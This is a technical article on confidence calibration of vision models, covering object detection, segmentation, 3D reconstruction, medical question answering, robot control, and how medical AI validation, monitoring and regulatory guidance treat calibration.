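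Park and colleagues propose averaging over real objects instead of boxes. For each object, their measure computes a Brier score from the average class probabilities of all the kept boxes that overlap it enough. An object with no such box gets a score of 1. In the street scene, the score at one overlap threshold would be about 0.90, because 90 of the 100 pedestrians have no box. For most of the DETR models they tested, the measure was best at a confidence threshold of about 0.3, which many earlier studies had used by convention, but for one model it was best at about 0.5. A confident box on an empty road doesn't affect the score, because it overlaps no real object. D-ECE does penalise such a box, which is a reason to report both.

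The training loss also distorts confidence here in the same way as class weights. DETR typically counts errors on "background" only a tenth as much as errors on objects. Park and colleagues prove that if training pairs a box with a real object with probability $P$, the loss is lowest when the box's total probability for all object classes is

$$\frac{P}{P + 0.1\,(1-P)}$$

For $P = 0.5$ this is 91%. The distortion is negligible when it is clear which box belongs to which object, because $P$ is then close to 0 or 1, but it could be large in crowded or ambiguous scenes.

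In object detection, simple recalibration has held up well against training designed to improve calibration. *Correctness Metric Matters* reports that Kuzucu and colleagues compared the two more fairly in 2024. Recalibrating with isotonic regression beat a detector trained specifically for calibration by more than 7 points of D-ECE (detection expected calibration error) on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They also criticised earlier comparisons for evaluating different sets of boxes for different detectors and for ignoring missed objects.

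Ensembles need an extra rule, because their members may not find the same objects. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* groups overlapping boxes and averages their confidences, counting a missing box as 0. If three of five detectors find a cell with 90% confidence and two find nothing, the ensemble's confidence is 54%. Any one of these detectors alone would have either reported the cell with 90% confidence or missed it.

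### Is the road empty?

A self-driving car needs to know whether the space ahead is free, but a detector gives confidences only for the boxes it draws. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested whether recalibration could turn the outputs of two common detectors into probabilities that a region is empty. For regions of one fixed size, the ECE was 0.99 before correction, 0.54 after temperature scaling and 0.002 after Platt scaling.

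An ECE of 0.99 means that the detectors' outputs implied almost no chance of empty space in regions that were nearly always empty. Temperature scaling can raise such a probability only to 50%, which fits the remaining error of about one half. Platt scaling can raise it further, but its success did not extend to regions of other sizes. When the researchers applied the same correction to those, calibration was about as bad as with no correction.

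A probability for each pixel does not determine the probability for a region. Suppose a model gives every pixel a 99.9% chance of being empty, and these probabilities are correct. Multiplying them gives a region of 1,000 pixels a 37% chance of being empty, and one of 10,000 pixels a 0.005% chance. The multiplication assumes that pixels are independent, but a pedestrian covers many neighbouring pixels, so the true chance that a region is empty is much higher. A model with perfectly calibrated pixel probabilities can therefore still be useless for deciding whether to drive on.

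### Segmentation

A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, or every voxel (3D pixel) of a medical scan, for example as "tumour" or "background". Developers usually measure its accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the size of the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the sum of their sizes, so a perfect outline scores 1.

ECE can look excellent here because most voxels are easy. Suppose a scan has a million voxels. The model labels 980,000 background voxels correctly with 99.9% confidence, and gives the 20,000 voxels around the edge of a tumour 90% confidence although only 70% of those labels are right. The ECE is

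$$0.98 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.20 \approx 0.005$$

The model's average error is half a point, but it is overconfident by 20 points in the only place where a surgeon or radiotherapist needs guidance.

Barfoot, Garcia-Peraza-Herrera and colleagues (2025), in *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, therefore use average calibration error (ACE), which gives every confidence bin equal weight no matter how many voxels it holds. In the example, with one bin for each group, ACE would be 0.10. They trained the same network on four public datasets, choosing the checkpoint with the best Dice score, and compared temperature scaling with a new training loss that penalises ACE directly:

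| Scans | Dice, standard training | ACE, standard training | ACE, temperature scaling | ACE, new loss | Dice, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.871 | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.864 |
| Abdominal organs | 0.883 | 0.107 | 0.093 | 0.087 | 0.879 |
| Brain tumours | 0.905 | 0.146 | 0.135 | 0.102 | 0.888 |
| Kidneys and kidney tumours | 0.859 | 0.171 | 0.145 | 0.109 | 0.860 |

The brain tumour model had the best Dice score of the four and the second-worst calibration. The new loss lowered ACE on all four datasets, but it also lowered the Dice score on three of them. Temperature scaling gave part of the calibration improvement without changing the outlines. The comparison somewhat favours the new loss, because Barfoot and colleagues trained the models to reduce ACE and then judged them by it. ECE improved much less. Another weakness of ACE is that a bin with a handful of voxels counts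 as much as one with millions.

Part of the overconfidence probably comes from the usual training loss, which adds a Dice term to cross-entropy. The Dice term rewards sharp, confident outlines. Training with cross-entropy alone lowered ACE by 3% to 6% but produced slightly worse outlines, so developers have a reason to keep the Dice term.

Every scan contains enough voxels for its own reliability diagram, so Barfoot and colleagues could measure calibration for each patient. The ACE values in the table are averages over individual scans. When they pooled the voxels of all patients first, the ACE of the brain tumour model was only 0.060 instead of 0.146, because overconfidence in one patient's scan offset underconfidence in another's. Some of the difference may be noise, as a single scan has few voxels in the middle bins. Temperature scaling, which used a single temperature for all patients,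 cut the pooled error almost in half, from 0.060 to 0.033, but reduced the average error per patient only from 0.146 to 0.135.

A well-calibrated model also may not have low confidence where it makes errors. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) notes that uncertainty concentrates at the edges of objects. This helps reveal an outline that is slightly off, but if a model misses a small tumour completely, there may be no predicted edge to draw attention to it.

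### 3D reconstruction

Recent reconstruction models turn a few photographs of a scene into a 3D point for every pixel. They also give each point a confidence, which other software uses to discard or down-weight unreliable points. This confidence is not a probability. It is a number above 1 that acts as a weight during training, where the loss for pixel $i$ is

$$C_i e_i - \alpha \ln C_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the distance between the predicted and true points, $C_i$ is the confidence and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term multiplies each error by the confidence, and the second penalizes low confidence so that the model does not set it low everywhere. The loss is lowest when $C_i = \alpha / e_i$, so $\alpha / C_i$ can be read as the model's estimate of its error. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a confidence of 10 implies an estimated error of 0.02.

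Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, compared the error implied by a model's confidence with the actual error for seven models on 13 datasets. The confidences were useful for ranking errors. Within an image, the median rank correlation between expected and actual error was 0.43, and it was at least 0.10 in 166 of 168 combinations of model, dataset and type of output. But the expected errors were too small, with the actual error 2.4 times as large in the median case.

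Overconfidence was worst at the highest confidence levels. For the model MASt3R, actual errors were about twice the expected size at the lowest confidences and 15 times the expected size at the highest. A range that should have contained 90% of its errors contained only 29%. Software that keeps only points above a fixed confidence would therefore keep points that are more accurate than the rest, but whose accuracy is the most overstated.

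Deng and colleagues tested whether the models just needed more training. They trained a new confidence output for one model, DUSt3R, until it reached the optimum of the loss. The new output was calibrated on the training images but overconfident on others, the same pattern that overfitting produces in classifiers. Another model, StreamVGGT, had learned from a teacher model's outputs instead of measured distances. Its confidence was close to calibrated against the teacher, but its errors against the measured distances were 2.2 times as large as its confidence implied, because that confidence did not account for the teacher's own mistakes.

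A correction with two constants repaired most of the problem. If $\hat{\sigma}$ is the expected error, the corrected value is

$$\hat{\sigma}' = e^{c}\,\hat{\sigma}^{\,b}$$

Across all combinations, the median value of $b$ was 0.65, so when a model's expected error doubled, its actual error rose only by a factor of about 1.6. A single multiplier, the closest equivalent of a temperature, corrected the average but left the most confident predictions overconfident and the least confident ones underconfident. When both constants were fitted on half of a dataset's scenes, the expected errors for the other half were off by a factor of 1.11, compared with 1.35 when the constants came from the other twelve datasets.

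The correction still failed for most individual scenes. Over a whole dataset, the corrected ranges contained 90% of the errors, as intended, but only a third of the scenes came within five percentage points of that figure. Using a separate multiplier for each scene raised the share of scenes that did to 87%, but fitting it requires the true distances in that scene, which nobody has in practice.

Models in this field can be underconfident as well as overconfident. UniDepth v2 estimates distances from a single photograph and directly predicts the error in its estimates. The predicted errors were 3 to 34 times as large as the actual ones.

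### Medical questions and robot control

Vision-language models answer questions about an image in words. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight of them on questions about medical scans, such as which organ a picture shows. They sampled 20 answers to each question and used how often the answers agreed as the model's confidence. Every model was overconfident, by 19 to 34 points. Larger models were no better calibrated. Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters was right 61% of the time with an average confidence of 94%, and with 32 billion it was right 65% of the time with an average confidence of 95%.

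Changing the prompt did not reliably improve calibration, but Platt scaling did. When Byun and colleagues asked mid-sized models to state their confidence as a number, Platt scaling reduced ECE on free-text questions from 0.419 to 0.042. Like temperature scaling with two classes, Platt scaling doesn't change how answers rank by confidence, and that ranking sometimes barely separated right answers from wrong ones. On questions with a fixed choice of answers, the smaller Qwen3-VL's confidence had an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. Adding a measure of how well an answer is grounded in the image raised the AUROC to 0.64.

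*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) studied models that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. It used the average probability of the chosen movements as the confidence that the robot would complete its task. In simulation, two of the four models tended to be better calibrated on tasks where they succeeded more often, and the other two showed no clear trend.

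Calibration also changed during a task. For the model studied most closely, it improved until about halfway and then levelled off or got worse. One reason is that the model may give the obvious next movement a high probability even after the task has failed, for example when the robot has knocked over the bottle it was supposed to put on the rack. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced ECE by up to about 40%. All of these tests were in simulation, so they provide little evidence yet about real robots, where lighting, wear and unfamiliar objects add further shifts.

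### What carries over between tasks

The direction of the error and the quality of the ranking both vary across these models. Some were overconfident and others underconfident, and the ranking was useful in 3D reconstruction but close to chance on some medical questions. The recurring problem is a mismatch between the outcome that training rewards and the one the user cares about. The robot models learned to predict movements rather than success, and StreamVGGT learned to match a teacher rather than the measured scene. The retinal models have the same problem if the class weights explain their results. A developer can often correct the mismatch on average by fitting a correction to labelled examples of the outcome that matters, though some problems need an offset as well as a multiplier.

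Those examples have to come from many patients or scenes. A single scan can have more than 100 million voxels, but they all belong to one patient. Deng and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole scenes instead of pixels, because pixels in the same scene share a camera and a range of distances, and their errors tend to occur together.

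## What should a validation report besides accuracy?

Most medical-imaging papers report how often a model is right or how well it separates the classes, but not whether its confidence is reliable. Checking confidence takes little extra computation. Finding enough labelled images that were not used for training or recalibration is harder.

### How often studies report calibration

Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, reviewed the image-classification papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical-imaging conference, and found that 72.4% reported accuracy and 3.3% reported ECE. The full list of metrics used in these papers includes neither the Brier score nor negative log-likelihood (NLL).

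*Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) found a higher share, with 28 of 91 studies from 2025 of AI on brain and spine scans reporting calibration. But the review searched for papers that mention terms such as "external validation" or "bias", which favours researchers who take validation seriously. Of the 28 studies, 25 showed a calibration curve (another name for a reliability diagram), 4 gave a Brier score and 2 gave an ECE.

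More counts come from radiomics, which turns medical scans into many measurements, such as a tumour's shape and texture, and feeds them to a predictive model. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic*, a 2026 review, cites figures for predicting whether the virus HPV is present in a throat cancer and for predicting MGMT methylation, a chemical change in brain tumours. *CT-Based Peritumoral and Perirenal Fat Radiomics in Renal Cell Carcinoma* covers 25 studies of kidney cancer.

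| Studies | Source | Reported accuracy or discrimination | Reported calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification at MICCAI 2023 | Christodoulou and colleagues | 72% accuracy, 55% area under the curve | 3% (ECE) |
| Brain and spine scans, 2025 | Sulaimanov and colleagues | – | 31% (any measure) |
| HPV in throat cancer | *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* | 89% | 5% |
| MGMT in brain tumours | *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* | 100% | 8% |
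| Kidney cancer | *CT-Based Peritumoral and Perirenal Fat Radiomics in Renal Cell Carcinoma* | – | 40% (curve), 12% (number) |

The reviews applied different standards, so the 3% and 40% figures are not directly comparable. All the reviews cover medical images, and practices may differ in research on everyday photographs.

Many papers also omit the uncertainty of their main results. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for a model's true performance, given the limited number of test images. It is unrelated to the confidence a model assigns to a prediction. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined 221 segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023. More than half reported no measure of variability, and only one paper gave confidence intervals.

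### A validation in order

The eye clinic described earlier releases a photograph labelled "healthy" without review if the network's confidence is above 98%, because a missed disease is 50 times as bad as an extra review. A validation for this clinic could have six steps:

1. Write down the threshold, the acceptable error rate and the patient groups to check before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise the developer can pick a threshold that looks good on these particular images by luck.
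2. Split the labelled photographs by patient into one set for fitting a correction and another for testing. If the same images serve both purposes, a useless correction can look perfect. Histogram binning, for example, always has an ECE of exactly zero on the images used to fit it if the tester keeps the same bins.
3. Report accuracy and a proper score, before and after the correction. If ECE falls but the Brier score gets worse, the correction has probably erased useful differences between images.
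4. Draw a reliability diagram with an interval for each bin. The diagram exposes overconfidence at particular confidence levels, and the intervals show which gaps could be due to chance.
5. Apply the 98% threshold, then count the missed diseases among the released photographs and the share of photographs released. This exposes confident errors, and also a network that looks safe only because it releases almost nothing.
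6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each camera and patient group, and on photographs from the clinic that will use the network. This exposes errors that cancel between groups and corrections that don't transfer.

The retinal benchmark by Jebeli and colleagues is a good model for the second step. They left the photographs used for fitting out of the final results, kept each patient's photographs together where they had patient identifiers, and searched for near-duplicates across the training and test sets.

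*Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues) shows what happens without the fifth step. The study tested two vision models for a search-and-rescue robot on simulated images of a disaster site and on photographs of a physical copy of it. The share of pixels that one of them, a segmentation model, labelled confidently enough to count fell from 6% in simulation to 1% on the photographs, which would have left the robot with no information about almost all of the scene. The model's scores covered only those pixels, and they made it seem far better on the photographs. Its accuracy rose from 54% to 98.5%, its ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.035, and its Brier score fell from 0.899 to 0.041.

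The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, describes a similar problem in draft guidance from January 2025. In its example, two devices use the same model to detect a skin disease, but one rejects more photographs as low quality. That device can appear more accurate because it has discarded difficult cases. The FDA suggests repeating the analysis, counting every rejected photograph as an error. If a device is right on 95% of 800 photographs and has rejected another 200, its worst-case accuracy is 76%.

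The robot tests also show why the sixth step has to include the correction itself. A temperature fitted on simulated images raised the segmentation model's ECE on real photographs 18-fold. The model had been very overconfident in simulation, so the temperature probably lowered its confidence where it was nearly always right. The other model classifies patches of terrain, and isotonic regression fitted in simulation cut its ECE on real photographs by 82%. A 2026 review of brain scans in Alzheimer's disease, *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis in Alzheimer's*, likewise advises researchers to recheck uncertainty on outside data and not to assume that one threshold suits every setting.

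The intervals in the fourth step are easy to make too narrow. The terrain classifier's ECE rose from 0.385 in simulation to 0.403 on real photographs. When Argüello Ron and colleagues treated every patch as independent, the 95% interval for this rise was 0.005 to 0.032, which suggests a real change. When they resampled whole images, the interval was about three times as wide, from −0.022 to 0.059, so the rise could be due to chance. The thousands of patches came from only 52 simulated and 72 real images. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) warns that overly narrow intervals create false certainty because they may miss the model's true performance. A tester with several photographs per patient should resample patients.

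### How many images this takes

Among the MICCAI classification papers with a separate test set, the median set had 500 images. Ten bins of equal size would hold 50 images each. If 90% of the predictions in a bin are right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{50}} \approx 0.042$$

or about 4 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 79% to 96%. If the average confidence in that bin is 95%, the network could be almost perfectly calibrated there or overconfident by 15 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many images, or 2,000 in total. A quarter of the papers had 98 test images or fewer, which leaves about ten per bin.

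These test sets are often too small even for comparing accuracy. The median gap between the two best methods was one percentage point, and Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that establishing a gap that small requires at least 4,000 test images, eight times the median test set size.

Small test sets can also make a network look worse calibrated than it is. In *Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models for breast cancer*, all five networks had a higher ECE on a small set of ultrasound images than on two larger sets of microscope images. The researchers point out that the estimate is more variable when there are few images per bin. Having few images per bin also biases ECE upwards, so the networks may not have been less reliable on ultrasound.

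The report should separately count errors among the photographs released at the decision threshold. If the model is wrong on a share $e$ of released photographs, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent releases is $(1-e)^n$. For an error rate of 1%, this drops below 5% at $n = 299$. So after about 300 releases without a missed disease, the clinic can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1%. With one error, it needs about 470 releases to reach the same conclusion, and with two, about 630.

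If the network releases a third of all photographs, the clinic needs 900 labelled photographs to get 300 released ones. It needs another 900 for each patient group it wants to check to the same standard.

A good network can also fail because the test is too small. The clinic can accept an error rate of up to 2%, and about 150 releases without an error would establish that a network meets this limit. But a network with a true error rate of 1% has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 150 releases. With 1,000 releases, the clinic could allow 12 errors, and the same network would pass about 79% of the time.

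Passing this test doesn't prove that the threshold is right. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 released photographs have a confidence close to 100% and include 4 errors, while the other 100 are just above the threshold and include 8. The total of 12 is acceptable, but sending the 100 borderline photographs to the doctor would have cost less than releasing them with an 8% error rate. The clinic should check photographs just above the threshold separately and may need to raise the threshold.

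### Monitoring without labels

Once the network is in use, the clinic receives new photographs every day but few new labels. The doctor sees only the photographs with a "diseased" or low-confidence prediction, so a high-confidence "healthy" prediction for a diseased eye may go unnoticed for years.

Developers can estimate accuracy without labels by averaging the confidences of $M$ new predictions:

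$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat{p}_i$$

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that this estimate is often too optimistic because networks tend to be overconfident. Its error equals the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the new images. For the network whose accuracy fell from 90% to 60% in fog while its confidence fell only from 90% to 80%, the estimate would be 80%. The monitor would therefore show a drop of 10 points when the real drop was 30.

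Fitting a temperature on the original validation images corrects the model's confidence estimates only for similar images. The correction is therefore least dependable when the clinic's images differ from the validation set, which is also when the clinic most needs reliable estimates.

When a disease is rare, a small calibration error in the common class can also distort the estimate of how many patients the network misses. Suppose the network labels 50 of 1,000 photographs "diseased" with an average confidence of 80%, and 950 "healthy" with an average confidence of 99%. Its probabilities imply 40 detected cases and 9.5 missed ones, so it appears to detect 81% of all disease. If 3% of the "healthy" group are actually ill instead of the implied 1%, there are 28.5 missed cases and the network detects only 58%. The estimated accuracy would be 98% and the real accuracy 96%, so monitoring accuracy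 alone would barely reveal the problem.

Models trained on unbalanced data are often overconfident when they predict the common class and underconfident when they predict the rare one, and a single temperature adjusts both in the same direction. Li and colleagues therefore fit a separate correction for each class. Their tool, MOVAL, also estimates measures such as sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the model detects. They report that it cut estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks and by more than half on segmentation. These results come from the developers' own tests, which mainly covered changes in how the images were taken. MOVAL still learns its corrections from labelled images from the original source, so its estimates could also be wrong if the model becomes overconfident in a new way.

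A sudden fall in average confidence is a reason to investigate, but a steady average does not show that accuracy has held up. The clinic should also track the share of photographs it releases, which needs no labels. In the robot tests, this kind of check would have caught the fall in the share of pixels kept from 6% to 1%, while the model's high confidence on the remaining pixels would have looked reassuring.

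To measure the error rate itself, the clinic needs a doctor to review a random sample of the released photographs. The referred photographs can't replace this sample because they exclude the confident predictions whose errors the clinic wants to find. If the doctor found no missed disease in a sample of 300, the upper bound on the error rate would again be about 1%, but only for the period and cameras the sample covers.

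### What regulators and guidelines ask for

The FDA's draft guidance covers much of the six steps. The FDA recommends that developers keep test data away from the people who build the model, and that they generally collect it at different sites from the training data. It says three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends reporting a confidence interval for every performance estimate, and breaking results down by patient group, site, equipment and decision threshold.

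The guidance is much less demanding about calibration. Developers should explain "any calibration of the model output", but this covers only how they calibrated it, not whether the calibration worked. The guidance lists calibration plots among the suggested evaluation methods for devices that output a continuous risk score, but not for those that output only a yes or no. The FDA calls diagnostic accuracy the key assessment for diagnostic devices in general.

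The FDA also considers the uncertainty of a device's outputs important and suggests studying it by repeating measurements on the same patient. This is worth doing, but it does not test calibration. A network that makes the same prediction with 99% confidence for every image of an eye is perfectly repeatable but may still be badly overconfident.

These are non-binding draft recommendations. In October 2026, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising them is among the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

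The EU AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to Argüello Ron and colleagues, Article 13 aims to make a system's outputs interpretable to its users, and Article 15 calls for appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. To serve these aims, they recommend reporting calibration and the share of the scene that a model labels. A percentage that users mistake for a reliable probability would work against interpretability, but this argument rests on the law's purpose rather than on an explicit calibration test.

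They also cite guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, on uncertainty in AI benchmarks. This uncertainty concerns how precisely a test measures performance. A model can still give wrong confidences even when its accuracy has been measured very precisely.

Guidelines for medical research are more explicit about calibration. *Explanation and Elaboration with Examples for METRICS (METRICS-E3)*, which explains a quality checklist for radiomics, calls for a calibration measure or plot for at least the test set. A study does not meet this item if it reports only discrimination or mentions calibration without giving results. Sulaimanov and colleagues treated calibration as one of six reporting areas when they assessed 91 studies against two wider guidelines, CLAIM for AI in medical imaging and TRIPOD-AI for prediction models. None of the studies complied fully.

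A study can score well on a checklist that adds up many items even if it doesn't report calibration. In the kidney cancer review, 21 of the 25 studies earned a METRICS rating of "good" or "excellent", although only 10 showed a calibration curve. A journal that wants calibration results has to require them separately.

### When accuracy is enough

Calibration makes no difference to a decision that doesn't use the confidence. Suppose a device shows only "healthy" or "diseased", and the clinic always responds to each label the same way. Two networks that give the same labels then lead to the same treatment, even if one is badly overconfident. The clinic needs to know how often each label is wrong, which supports the FDA's emphasis on diagnostic accuracy. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because a network that calls everyone healthy is 96% accurate when 4% of patients are ill. The clinic needs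 separate error rates for diseased and healthy patients.

As Jaeger and colleagues argued, the same reasoning covers a fixed confidence threshold if the developer has counted the errors at that threshold on suitable images. But the result applies only to the threshold tested. Suppose another clinic considers a missed disease 20 times as bad as an extra review, rather than 50 times. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, the clinic can calculate directly that its best threshold is 95%. Otherwise, it needs a new test with labelled photographs.

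Confidence can also affect decisions even when no person sees it. Software may use it to reject poor photographs, pass difficult ones to a larger model or estimate accuracy after release. A developer who relies on accuracy alone has to check that the software does none of these things, and check again when the product changes. If an update starts showing doctors "healthy, 99%" instead of "healthy", the labels and the accuracy stay the same, but the old validation contains no evidence that the 99% is right.
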